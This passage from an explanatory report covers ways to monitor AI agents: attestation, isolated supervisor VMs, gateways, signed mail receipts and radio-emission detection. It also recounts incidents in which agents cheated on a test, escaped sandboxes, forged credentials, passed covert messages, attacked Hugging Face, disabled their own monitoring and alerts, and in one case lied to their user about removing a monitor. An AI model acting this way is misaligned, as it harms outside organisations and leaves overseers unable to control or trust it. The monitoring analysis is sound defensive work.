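Alice's company needs some way to know that the protected service is really running, and that the cloud provider has not started a different virtual machine in its place. Remote attestation lets a computer elsewhere, the verifier, check what software the virtual machine started with. On SEV-SNP it works roughly as follows:

1. **Measure.** The physical machine loads the virtual machine's initial image, which contains boot code but no secrets. AMD's secure processor, a small separate processor on the chip, calculates a hash of the image, *m*.
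2. **Sign.** The verifier sends a random number, *n*. The virtual machine passes *n* to the secure processor, which returns a report containing *m*, *n* and the version of its firmware, *v*. It signs the report with a key registered with AMD.
3. **Send.** The virtual machine sends the signed report to the verifier. The hypervisor can block the report, but any change to it would invalidate the signature.
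4. **Compare.** The verifier checks the signature, then accepts the report only if *n* is the number it sent, *v* is recent enough and *m* equals the expected hash, *m*\*.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. After the last step, the verifier can release a secret to the virtual machine, such as the password for Alice's email account.

*Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) lists two kinds of signing key. The usual kind is unique to the chip and, according to *SNPGuard*, is derived from secrets stored in the chip's fuses.

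*SoK* (2025) found that the hash *m* typically covers only the virtual firmware, the first code to run. Somebody could then replace the kernel or the agent's runtime without changing *m*. A set of patches called measured direct boot extends the measurement to what the firmware loads next.

The system keeps a running measurement of programs that start later by adding each one's hash to a hash chain before it runs, as in tamper-evident logs. The chain covers only the programs that the system measures.

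The verifier also has to trust the chip maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, says users rely on AMD's manufacturing, key management and firmware, and trust the operator of the physical machine not to mount invasive physical attacks. Its threat model also excludes side channels, software bugs and loss of service.

### Approved software and an unapproved email

Suppose the measurement covers everything on Alice's virtual machine, and the verifier confirms every hash. Her agent then opens a document containing a hidden instruction and sends the summary to a stranger. The approved runtime executed the SendEmail call with the approved mail program, so a new attestation report would be as valid as the first.

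The table shows how several attacks would affect the measurement.

| Attack | Does the verifier find a mismatch? |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker replaces the mail program in the image before the machine starts | Yes, if the measurement covers that program |
| The document contains a hidden instruction | No, because the document is data that approved software reads later |
| The staff directory contains a false address | No, for the same reason |
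| The attacker exploits a kernel flaw after the machine starts | No, because the hash describes the kernel as it was loaded |
| The agent installs a malicious package while running | Only if the system measures each package before running it |
| The malicious package was already in the image when the company calculated *m*\* | No, because the company has approved it by mistake |

The last row could have applied to anyone who built an image during the few hours when PyPI offered the malicious versions of LiteLLM. The measurement also doesn't cover the model when it runs on its provider's servers.

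Attestation identifies a program but not a workflow, which is one particular run of that program. The same software can send an email to Bob or to a stranger, and its hash is the same in both runs. Abdollahi and colleagues likewise say of their own system that attestation does not prove an agent is honest or that measured software "remains uncompromised".

Attestation can still support evidence about the workflow, but only if the attested software includes a component that the agent cannot access and that observes the agent's actions and keeps its own record of them.

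### A second virtual machine between the agent and the network

Airlock puts the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the software that supervises it in another. The agent's machine has no usable network connection or disk of its own, so everything it sends out or stores must go through the second machine. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the kernel of the agent's machine and that the hypervisor may be helping the attacker.

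If Alice's agent sends its email through a web service, the SendEmail call goes through these steps:

1. The mail program asks for a connection to the service, and a small program called the broker forwards the request to the second machine.
2. The supervisor there checks the destination against a policy that the user set in advance.
3. A logging program writes a record of the connection to Azure Confidential Ledger, an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, and waits for confirmation.
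4. The connection opens. The agent has only a fake password, and the supervisor replaces it with the real one.

An attacker with kernel control can stop the broker, but the agent then has no connection. The attacker cannot read the real password unless a service includes it in a reply.

The log's first record is the second machine's attestation token. The token identifies the log's signing key and the machine's current start-up, so a forger cannot copy a genuine token onto a false log. The log also includes the policies in force, so someone outside the company could check which rules applied to an agent as well as what it did. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website that accepts requests only from agents under a known policy.

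The four calls in Alice's task would leave uneven traces:

| Call | Likely record in Airlock |
| --- | --- |
| OpenFile | The file the agent opened, and the decision to allow it |
| Summarize | A connection to the model provider, if the agent opens a new one |
| ComposeEmail | None, unless it writes a file |
| SendEmail | The connection to the mail service, but not the recipient |

The system would log a connection to an unfamiliar server, or deny it if the policy required. The log would not show an email sent to the wrong person through a permitted service, because it covers connections and not the messages inside them. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of permitted services from their guarantees. To save space, the log also combines all reads and writes of an open file into one record, so an agent that keeps one connection open could probably send two emails and leave a single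 record.

If an attacker later takes over the second machine, the entries already in the outside ledger remain. The attacker could still change the last few seconds of records for file accesses, address lookups and unencrypted web requests, because those actions do not wait for confirmation. New encrypted web connections do wait, so each one is recorded before it proceeds.

The researchers ran 12 benchmark tasks six times each, using the agent OpenClaw with GPT-6.1 Sol. Airlock increased the average time per task from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. The log added another 4%, bringing the average to 95.0 seconds. Most of this came from waiting 259 milliseconds for each of about 15 connections. The slowdown looks small partly because the model accounted for over 70% of the total time. Local processing alone took 33% longer.

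These figures are provisional. No commercial processor had the necessary Arm features, so the researchers emulated them on a small development board. The number of steps also varied between runs, and the disk-heavy tasks appeared to finish 4% faster with Airlock than without it. The baseline also ran in a confidential virtual machine, so the comparison excludes the overhead of using one. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

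Airlock also does only moderately well on Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely. It adds about 12,600 lines of code, but its guarantees also depend on the full Linux kernel that runs on the second machine. The agent can reach that kernel only through a narrow interface, which should make it much harder to attack than a kernel the agent runs on directly.

Airlock is designed to withstand a hostile kernel and hypervisor without a radio receiver, which weakens Gan and colleagues' case for radio monitoring. However, Airlock requires moving the agent to new hardware, whereas a receiver can monitor an existing machine.

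### Overhead, visibility and points of failure

The overheads in the table come from different workloads and are not directly comparable.

| Placement | Overhead | What it can see of SendEmail | What a level 3 attacker can still do | Who can defeat it at level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypervisor introspection | Grows with the number of checks | The mail program and its arguments, if the monitor stops the guest at the right moment | Hide programs and falsify details in memory | Whoever controls the hypervisor |
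| DPU | None on the host, according to NVIDIA; under 1% for Copilot | The mail program, if it is running at the next read | Show the card false memory, or change entries before it reads them | Whoever controls the card |
| Protected log, as in Veil | Time to switch privilege levels | What the audit rules cover | Withhold or falsify new entries | Whoever controls the logging service or the chip's firmware |
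| Airlock | 7%, or about 11% with the log, on emulated hardware | The connection, but not the recipient | Misuse permitted files and services | Whoever controls the second machine or the chip's firmware |

A level 1 attacker cannot disable any of these monitors, but the semantic gap may still hide the hijack from them.

Some placements also conflict. Moving an agent into a confidential virtual machine generally stops a DPU from reading its memory, just as it stops the hypervisor, but the DPU can still supervise data entering and leaving the machine. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving Airlock's checks, passwords and log onto a DPU, and say NVIDIA promotes a similar approach in its Sentry design for the BlueField-4. The DPU would need its own attestation, and the agent's machine must have no other route to the network.

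## Records kept by gateways, model providers and the systems agents act on

Some of the best records of an agent's actions are on machines that other people run. A gateway carries the agent's traffic or tool calls to the outside world, the model provider receives its prompts, and a mail server or cloud account acts on its requests. An attacker who controls the kernel of Alice's computer cannot edit any of these records, but each covers only part of what the agent does.

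### What a gateway can record and block

A network gateway is a machine that the host's traffic must pass through to reach other networks. It can log every connection and block those to unapproved network addresses. TLS hides the contents of an email from the gateway, so if an attacker replaces Bob's email address with a stranger's, the gateway's log entry for SendEmail will look the same apart from a few bytes.

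Some companies have the gateway decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again, which works only if the host accepts the gateway's certificate. The gateway can then read the recipient's address, but it also handles every password that crosses it, so it becomes a valuable target. It still cannot read anything the sender encrypted separately.

A tool gateway receives complete tool calls. For example, the runtime sends it a SendEmail call with the recipient, subject and body, and the gateway decides whether to pass the call on. The aiAuthZ service makes this kind of decision. A rule that allows email only to Bob would block a call with a changed recipient, even after an attacker had taken over the host's kernel.

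This protection fails if the host can reach the mail server directly with Alice's password. The gateway should therefore hold the password, much as Airlock's second virtual machine does, and the mail server should accept the agent's email only from the gateway.

OpenAI offers a related check in Codex called auto-review. A second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary tests on runs from the July 2026 incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, and code that acts without making a tool call would not be reviewed.

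A gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training environment reached a public chatbot on the internet while trying to identify the author of a blog post. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the agent got around the network restrictions through DNS, which translates domain names into network addresses. OpenAI then found similar cases. It has since limited DNS requests to a short list of domains and added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to stop this.

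### What the provider and the mail server can add

The model provider can read the request, and the mail server can read the email, because each is at the receiving end of an encrypted TLS connection. The provider records the address the model asked for, whereas the mail server records the address that received the email.

The table compares the four observers when Alice's agent normally sends all its email through a tool gateway. The network gateway does not decrypt traffic.

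| What happens | Network gateway | Tool gateway | Model provider | Mail server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden text makes the model choose a stranger's address | The usual mail server | The stranger's address | The stranger's address | The stranger's address |
| A malicious package changes Bob's address after the model replies | The usual mail server | The stranger's address | Bob's address | The stranger's address |
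| Malicious code uploads the document to another website | An unfamiliar address | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The agent copies the document to another folder on the host | Nothing | Nothing, unless file tools also use the gateway | The request, and the result the host reports | Nothing |

In the second case, the package can also report to the provider that the email reached Bob. The provider's copy would then look like a normal run, and only comparing it with the mail server's log would reveal the change.

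The third case leaves no record with the model provider because malicious code does not need the model's help, and it could also use a model from a different provider. Of the four, only the network gateway would reveal it, provided the website is unfamiliar. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents passed commands and results through datasets on Hugging Face's own site, so a list of destinations would have shown Hugging Face's machines contacting Hugging Face.

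A defender mostly has to rely on the host's own records for actions that stay on the host. An attacker must eventually send stolen data somewhere, but can delete Alice's files locally.

### A separate credential for each agent

If an agent logs in to a mail server with a user's password, the server cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Giving the agent its own account solves this. Issuing a new credential that is valid for only one run is better still, because every log entry can then be traced to a single run and a stolen credential stops working when that run ends.

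Even a separate credential does not show whether the agent or malicious code used it.

Both problems arose in July. By design, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents used this credential to leave each other messages, without exploiting a security flaw. A log of that account would not by itself have shown which agent wrote a message. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July.

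The agents attacked Hugging Face using its users' login credentials, including 14 they found in a single public dataset. An access log would therefore have listed users who had nothing to do with the attack. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the attack relied mainly on exposed credentials once the agents could run code. It recommends issuing short-lived credentials with few rights and monitoring the accounts that machines use.

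Where the agent's credential is stored also affects how an attacker who controls the host can use it. They can copy a password from the host's disk and use it later from anywhere. If the credential is a key that never leaves a security chip, they can use it only while they control the host. If a tool gateway holds the credential, they can use it only for calls the gateway allows.

### Receipts signed by the mail server

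A mail server sends a confirmation for each message it accepts. TLS lets the host check that the confirmation came from the server, but the host cannot prove this to anyone else. Both ends of a TLS connection share the keys that protect the data, so a dishonest host could have written the confirmation itself.

A digital signature would solve this problem. After accepting an email, the server could create the receipt

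*r* = (account, recipient, *H*(message), time, *n*, *i*)

and sign it with a private key. *H*(message) is a hash of the email, *n* is a random number that a verifier issued for this task, and *i* counts the emails the server has accepted from the account. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

If an attacker with kernel control sends the summary to a stranger, the receipt will contain the stranger's address. Changing the address to Bob's would invalidate the signature, and an old receipt for an email to Bob would have the wrong *n*.

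The attacker can still withhold a receipt. Withholding the last one leaves no gap in the numbering, just as cutting off the end of a log doesn't, so the verifier has to ask the server for the current count when the task ends. Alternatively, the server can send every receipt straight to the verifier.

Many mail servers already sign outgoing email with DKIM, which lets the receiving side check which domain sent it. The signature is a poor substitute for a receipt because it normally covers the visible "To" line, which can differ from the address the server delivers to. A copy sent to a stranger could still show "To: Bob" and have a valid signature.

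A receipt proves that the server accepted a particular message for a particular recipient from someone using the agent's credential. It cannot show that Alice wanted the email sent or that the summary is accurate.

The server's private key must stay off Alice's host, and the server's ordinary programs should not be able to read it either. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code inside Artifactory, read the key it used to sign login credentials, and forged an administrator credential that Artifactory accepted. Six days later, agents running a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and forged another. Anyone who stole a receipt key could forge receipts in the same way. A hardware security module, a device that signs data but never releases its key, would prevent the theft. An attacker who controlled the server could still use the module to sign false receipts, but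 only until the owner removed the attacker from the server.

The verifier also needs a trustworthy copy of the public key. If Alice's host supplies it, an attacker there can substitute their own.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents tried to cheat in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, by finding the solutions online. No outside attacker was involved. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through Artifactory, in effect a gateway that served many sandboxes and could contact outside servers.

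The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board in Artifactory, and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about network scanning. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | Another alert follows after heavy agent activity makes Artifactory unavailable. Responders find that somebody has gained administrator control of it, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
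| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt Artifactory. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again. |
| 9 July | Two agents separately gain root access in the virtual machine that contains their sandbox. Network controls deny the second agent a direct connection, and it gets out through Artifactory. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
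| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual account activity. OpenAI links it to ExploitGym and begins stopping the runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face discover that they are investigating the same incident. |

The events of 9 July show both the strength and the weakness of a control outside the host. The network controls were outside the virtual machine, so they still blocked a direct connection after the agent had gained root access inside it. But they had to allow traffic to Artifactory, and flaws in Artifactory gave the agent another way out.

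On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributed the attack to a system of autonomous agents but said the company did not know which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The link emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files from an account its agents had used at another company to store stolen data and tools. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised what had happened when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

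The network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the storage account also matched what Hugging Face had found in its own investigation. Two unrelated attackers could have obtained the same leaked credential, but the three matches together made coincidence unlikely. By then, a week had passed since the agents' last known action at Hugging Face.

### How Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's logs covered only its own systems, but the agents directed much of the attack from a machine that belonged to neither company. There, they had root access inside a container running a program for testing code, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet.

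Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, which describes how the investigators reconstructed the attack:

1. While stopping the intrusion, they retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine.
2. They matched the logged actions to shell commands and to answers submitted in the test.
3. They used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to decipher most of the commands and data that the agents had encrypted.
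4. They compared the actions with Hugging Face's own logs.

The result was about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the last action came after the security team had cut off network access.

The number is a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs. It also includes actions that did no damage. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that every destructive request the agent sent to the cloud service included an option that only simulates the result. A log that left out the arguments would have made these requests look like attempts at sabotage.

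HiddenLayer, a security company, points out that the accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face are both reconstructions. The agents had root access to the outside machine, so they could have altered its logs. They also gained root access to at least one of Hugging Face's machines, so log entries stored only there are weaker evidence. Hugging Face says it had to separate real effects from decoy activity.

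Even so, the main outline is probably reliable, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had separate records and describe the same route into Hugging Face's systems. However, OpenAI published its report a month after Hugging Face's timeline and could have drawn on it.

The timeline refers to a single "agent", but METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), a later court complaint puts the number that attacked Hugging Face at about 700. Many of them acted through the same outside machine, so Hugging Face would have had trouble telling them apart.

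Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines avoided the blocks and kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days and advises other companies to have a suitable model ready before they need one.

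### Failures to record and failures to act

A missing record requires a different remedy from one that was ignored. The table applies this distinction to the July incident and to other cases OpenAI has disclosed since.

| Case | What OpenAI had at the time | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert of 27 June | An alert and a largely correct diagnosis | Responders let the run continue |
| Alert of 5 July | Evidence of administrator-level control | OpenAI fixed the known flaws, but the leaders of the response did not know how the agents were communicating |
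| Internet access from 8 July | Records that later allowed OpenAI to date events to the minute | OpenAI reports no alert until 19 July |
| Access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June | Records of the agent's activity | OpenAI did not find the case until 11 August |
| Internet access through DNS on 20 September | An alert after about 15 minutes | The run continued for about two and a half hours |
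| Suppressed alerts on 3 October | A working alert system | An agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team |
| Missing monitor, discovered on 6 October | A monitor connected to the original program | An agent removed the connection while moving the program |

Only the last case is clearly a failure to record. A better monitor would have made no difference on 27 June, because the responders already knew that the agents were using Artifactory to communicate and reach other parts of the network.

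OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The headline of Constantin (2026) makes a stronger claim: *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Stopping the tests in June would probably have prevented this attack, but the agents had learned some of the same behaviour in training and might have tried again elsewhere.

The response was slow partly because the agents' behaviour did not fit OpenAI's existing categories for safety and security incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had turned to unacceptable methods because the tasks were hard.

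Even a few hours' delay in responding to an alert can do harm. On 19 July, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

OpenAI's August report set a stricter rule that responders who are paged should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September case suggests that the rule was not yet working reliably, because the run went on for more than two hours even though a person began reviewing the alert about three minutes after it appeared. Mediafax also reports that in some reviews, an agent's failure to obtain the information it sought was mistaken for evidence that it had not reached the outside service, even though its requests had gone out.

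The two October cases involved coding agents working inside OpenAI. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the workplace chat system Slack, and took this to cover security alerts. The other falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. Both agents could change the monitoring of their own work or of the program they were working on. A gateway or receiving system run by a separate team would have prevented this only if the agents could not change its settings either.

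### Who learns about an incident

Mediafax reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. In some cases, an agent logged in with an exposed password. The organisation's log would then contain an ordinary successful login, which staff would have had little reason to investigate.

OpenAI contacted the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent entered the government's health portal. The agent had been looking for information about public spending on medicines and opened some private files, though the authorities say it did not access anyone's personal data.

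California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack and the company's safety claims. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that, according to the complaint, only 27 were made public. The higher figure counts losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

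In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI developer has identified. He also points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published. If the complaint's figures are right, most of the known cases had not been made public, and an affected organisation would have had to find the evidence in its own logs or wait for OpenAI to tell it.

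## Detecting hijacked workflows from electromagnetic emissions

A computer gives off weak radio signals that change with the work it does. A receiver beside the machine can record them without running software on the host, so an attacker who controls the kernel cannot edit the recording. In May 2026, Gan and colleagues described ClawGuard, a system they built to look for hijacked agent workflows in these signals. In their main test, it detected every attack and raised a false alarm on 1.16% of normal recordings. Their other results are much weaker, and some suggest that the main test was easier than real monitoring would be.

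### Why computation produces radio signals

A processor works by switching transistors on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a tiny electrical capacitance, which takes energy. The power a chip uses for this is roughly

*P* = α*CV*²*f*,

where *C* is the capacitance of its circuits, *V* is the supply voltage, *f* is the clock frequency and α describes how much of the circuitry switches in each clock cycle. A program changes α through the instructions it runs and the way it uses memory. The operating system can also change *V* and *f* to save energy. For example, if it raises the frequency by 50% and the voltage by 20%, power rises by a factor of 1.2² × 1.5, or about 2.2, even if α stays the same.

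Changes in power use change the current, and a changing current produces electromagnetic waves. Circuit boards, power lines and attached cables act as unintended antennas.

Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage*, explain how a program leaves its mark on these waves. The circuits draw a pulse of current at each tick of the clock, which produces a signal at the clock frequency. The program changes the size of the pulses, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its signal to carry sound. If the program repeats a loop every *T* seconds, extra peaks appear at

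*f* ± *n*/*T*, for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

One calibration program repeats a loop of 17 clock cycles. On a 600 MHz processor, its first pair of peaks would be about 35 MHz above and below the clock frequency. Less regular programs produce wider bumps or a single broad hump, which are harder to tell apart. An idle core produces one clean peak or none.

A receiver outside the case picks up a mixture of signals from the processor, memory, voltage regulators and other parts. In simplified form, it records

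*X*(*t*) = *H* × [*E*₁(*t*) + *E*₂(*t*) + …] + *N*(*t*),

where each *E* is the emission from one component, *N* is noise and *H* describes how the signal changes on its way to the receiver. *H* depends on the surroundings and on where the receiver is. Moving the receiver can therefore change the recording even if the computer repeats exactly the same work.

In Alice's task, Summarize would keep the processor and memory busy if the model ran on her own computer. If the model ran on its provider's servers, the host would mostly wait, and its emissions would carry little information about that step. SendEmail involves short bursts of activity and some waiting for the network, and its emissions would be almost the same whoever received the email.

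### WattsUpDoc and EDDIE

Researchers used physical signals to find malicious software long before anyone applied the idea to agents. In *WattsUpDoc*, Clark, Ransford and colleagues (2013) measured electrical power instead of radio signals. They put a small resistor in a wall socket, plugged in a device and recorded its power use 250,000 times a second. A classifier then labelled each five-second segment as normal or abnormal, based on 18 features such as the average and the energy at different frequencies.

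Clark and colleagues tested two machines with narrow jobs: a pharmaceutical compounder, which mixes liquids for intravenous feeding, and a substation computer, which controls industrial equipment. For the kinds of malware used in training, accuracy was above 94% on the compounder and above 98% on the substation computer. It fell to 84.2% and 91.3%, respectively, for malware the classifier had not seen. They excluded determined attackers who know about the monitor, because they thought ordinary malware was the more common problem in hospitals.

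*EDDIE* (2017) describes a monitor that uses electromagnetic emissions and needs no examples of malware. During training, it learns which peaks appear at each point in a program's normal execution. It then looks for peaks that don't belong there. In tests on a real device and in a simulator, it detected injected activity lasting only a few milliseconds, and even a few extra instructions inside an existing loop.

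These methods suit a machine that repeats a few tasks. An agent is harder to monitor because it may legitimately compile software in one run and search a database in the next.

### How ClawGuard turns a signal into a verdict

ClawGuard looks for patterns that last seconds, such as a burst of computation followed by disk activity and then a pause. The process has seven steps:

1. **Choose the carriers.** A carrier is the radio frequency that a receiver listens to. The defender runs a processor-heavy program and a memory-heavy program, leaves the machine idle for comparison, and measures the signal at many frequencies. For a carrier *f*, the useful quantities are Δ_CPU(*f*) = *P*_cpu(*f*) − *P*_idle(*f*) and Δ_RAM(*f*) = *P*_ram(*f*) − *P*_idle(*f*), where each *P* is the signal's power. One receiver should listen where Δ_CPU is large and the other where Δ_RAM is large.
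2. **Record.** Two HackRF One software-defined radios, which are inexpensive receivers that a computer controls, sit about 2 cm from the machine. Each takes 20 million samples a second.
3. **Divide.** The software cuts a 20-second recording into windows of 0.5 seconds, starting a new one every 0.25 seconds. This gives up to 79 overlapping windows, so a short attack can fill several of them without getting lost in the average for the whole recording.
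4. **Extract features.** The software turns each window into 320 numbers. They describe the energy at different frequencies, the shape of the spectrum, changes in strength over time and the relationship between the two receivers.
5. **Correct for drift.** The signal changes as the machine warms up and the surroundings vary. The software subtracts the average value of each feature in the current cycle (one pass through the list of skills) and divides by its standard deviation. It also removes any steady trend with temperature.
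6. **Classify.** A random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees, labels each window as background, normal or attack. It uses only the most informative features, usually 65 or 80 of the 320.
7. **Decide.** The software combines the labels or scores of all the windows and gives one verdict for the recording.

The hardware costs about $1,500. Once the features are ready, the classifier takes a median of 18 milliseconds per recording, but it has to wait for the recording to end. Alice's agent could have sent an email by then, so ClawGuard can detect an attack but can't be relied on to stop its first harmful call.

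Two receivers at these settings also produce a lot of data, about 80 MB a second or almost 7 TB a day. Gan and colleagues estimate that keeping only the extracted features would reduce this to about 50 GB a day.

### Detecting an attack and naming a skill

The main dataset contains 12,232 recordings of a laptop running 16 benign skills and 22 attack skills. The benign skills include database analysis, video streaming and compressing old logs. The attack skills are new versions of entries in an existing collection of agent attacks. According to the paper's appendix, one of the 22 just leaves the machine idle.

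The table gives four results from this laptop, all with the original pair of carriers. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random attack recording than to a random normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines precision (the share of the classifier's uses of a label that are correct) and recall (the share of that label's examples that the classifier finds) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average F1 across all labels.

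| Task | Recordings | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or normal, main test | 1,650 attack and 10,150 normal | AUC 0.9945; 100% of attacks detected, with 1.16% false alarms |
| Attack detector, pilot data | 299 attack recordings and part of the benign data | 83.3% to 86.1% of attacks detected, depending on the settings |
| Name the skill, three benign skills | 123 | Macro-F1 of 0.894 |
| Name the skill, 16 benign skills | 1,529 | Macro-F1 of 0.146 |

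In the main test, ClawGuard raised about 118 false alarms and missed nothing. It was good at identifying which of three skills was running but bad at identifying one of 16, where guessing would score about 0.06. Gan and colleagues also tested a classifier on all 120 pairs of benign skills. Guessing between two equally common skills would score about 0.5, and the classifier scored above 0.80 on only 12 pairs and below 0.55 on 37. It did best at telling a software build from log compression (0.956) and worst at telling database analysis from video streaming (0.435).

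ClawGuard's full design would recover the sequence of skills from the radio signal and compare it with the intended workflow. A classifier that scores 0.146 cannot reliably recover that sequence, and the researchers did not evaluate comparing whole workflows. The 100% figure is for attack detection in single recordings.

The system separates every attack from 16 varied kinds of normal work, which is surprising because it confuses database analysis with video streaming. Naming a skill is harder than detecting an attack. If all the attacks had something in common, the system might detect them without identifying which benign skill is running. But something other than the attacks themselves may have made them easier to separate.

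The pilot adds to this concern because the detector missed about one attack in seven on the same laptop and carriers. The paper does not explain why the detector did so much better in the main test or how the researchers assembled that test's 11,800 recordings. It separately describes only 299 attack recordings from the laptop on those carriers, whereas the main test has 1,650. It also doesn't say whether the researchers chose the alarm threshold on separate data. If they chose it using the scores of these same recordings, the combination of 100% and 1.16% is probably too optimistic, although this would not affect the AUC.

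A smaller experiment more closely resembled a real hijack. The researchers recorded 30 tasks in which they got the agent's planner to call an attack skill named after `rm`, the Unix command that deletes files. A simple classifier applied to each whole 20-second recording detected 55% of the attacks. The paper reports that dividing the recordings into short windows raised this to 83.3%, but it gives the same figure for the larger pilot, so the 55% and 83.3% may come from different recordings. The improvement is still plausible, because a brief deletion would have little effect on a 20-second average.

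### The signal at 1.8 GHz

For the original experiments, the researchers tuned one receiver to 1.8 GHz, which they expected to match the processor's clock, and the other to 105 MHz, which they expected to follow memory activity. They later checked these assumptions by surveying frequencies from 1 to 3,000 MHz.

The survey showed that a receiver fixed at 1.8 GHz can pick up a change just because the processor's clock has moved to or from that frequency. The operating system's governor raises the clock frequency when there is more work and lowers it when there is less. When the researchers held the clock frequency constant, the 1.8 GHz signals from an idle and a busy machine were almost the same. Gan and colleagues call the original result partly an artefact of frequency control.

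The artefact matters because the headline model relied mainly on features from the region around 1.8 GHz, and removing them lowered the AUC substantially. The effect is real, since the governor does respond to the workload. But the governor is software on the host, and ClawGuard is meant to work when the defender cannot trust the host's software. The effect could also differ on a machine with other power settings.

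The survey found better carrier frequencies. After the researchers fixed the clock frequency and switched to a more demanding memory program, the memory signal rose from 4.3 to 7.1 decibels above idle, or from about 2.7 to 5.1 times the idle power. The memory signal was clearest near 800 MHz, while the signal at 80 MHz tracked processor activity.

One of the paper's most useful lessons is to choose carriers by measurement. This also means the headline AUC comes from a setup the researchers no longer recommend.

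### A second test on new carriers

The researchers then made new recordings at 80 and 800 MHz. In one 98-minute session, they cycled through the attack list ten times and collected 440 GB of data. They tested the detector on each cycle after training it on the other nine.

The detector identified 90.3% of attack recordings and 70.0% of background recordings, for an overall accuracy of 88.3%. Gan and colleagues call this result more relevant to deployment than the original one. But the new dataset contains only recordings of attacks and an idle machine, with no benign skills, so it can't be used to measure how often ClawGuard would raise a false alarm while an agent compressed logs or built software. A detector could do well on these recordings just by distinguishing a busy computer from an idle one.

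The percentages also show how few background recordings there were. If *b* is the share of recordings that were background, then

70.0*b* + 90.3(1 − *b*) = 88.3,

so *b* is about 0.10. A program that labelled every recording as an attack would have been right about 90% of the time, which is slightly better than ClawGuard's overall accuracy. Such a program would be useless as a monitor, of course, because it would raise an alarm every time. ClawGuard raised one on 90.3% of attack recordings but only 30.0% of background recordings. The recordings clearly contain some information, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of it.

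The figures are consistent with the detector correctly classifying 84 of 93 attack recordings and 7 of 10 background recordings, which would mean one background recording in each of the ten cycles. The paper's appendix supports this reading because it reports that the detector labelled every background window as an attack in three cycles. With only ten background recordings, the true recognition rate for background could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

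Gan and colleagues describe these errors as conservative, since the detector more often classified background as an attack than an attack as background. False alarms are better than missed attacks, but staff would soon ignore a monitor that raised an alarm in three out of ten idle periods.

The results also cover only 14 attack classes, because filtering the recordings with event data from the host removed the others. The paper does not say whether the removed attacks were unusually short or hard to detect, so the 90.3% may not apply to the full list.

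### Separate recordings of benign and attack skills

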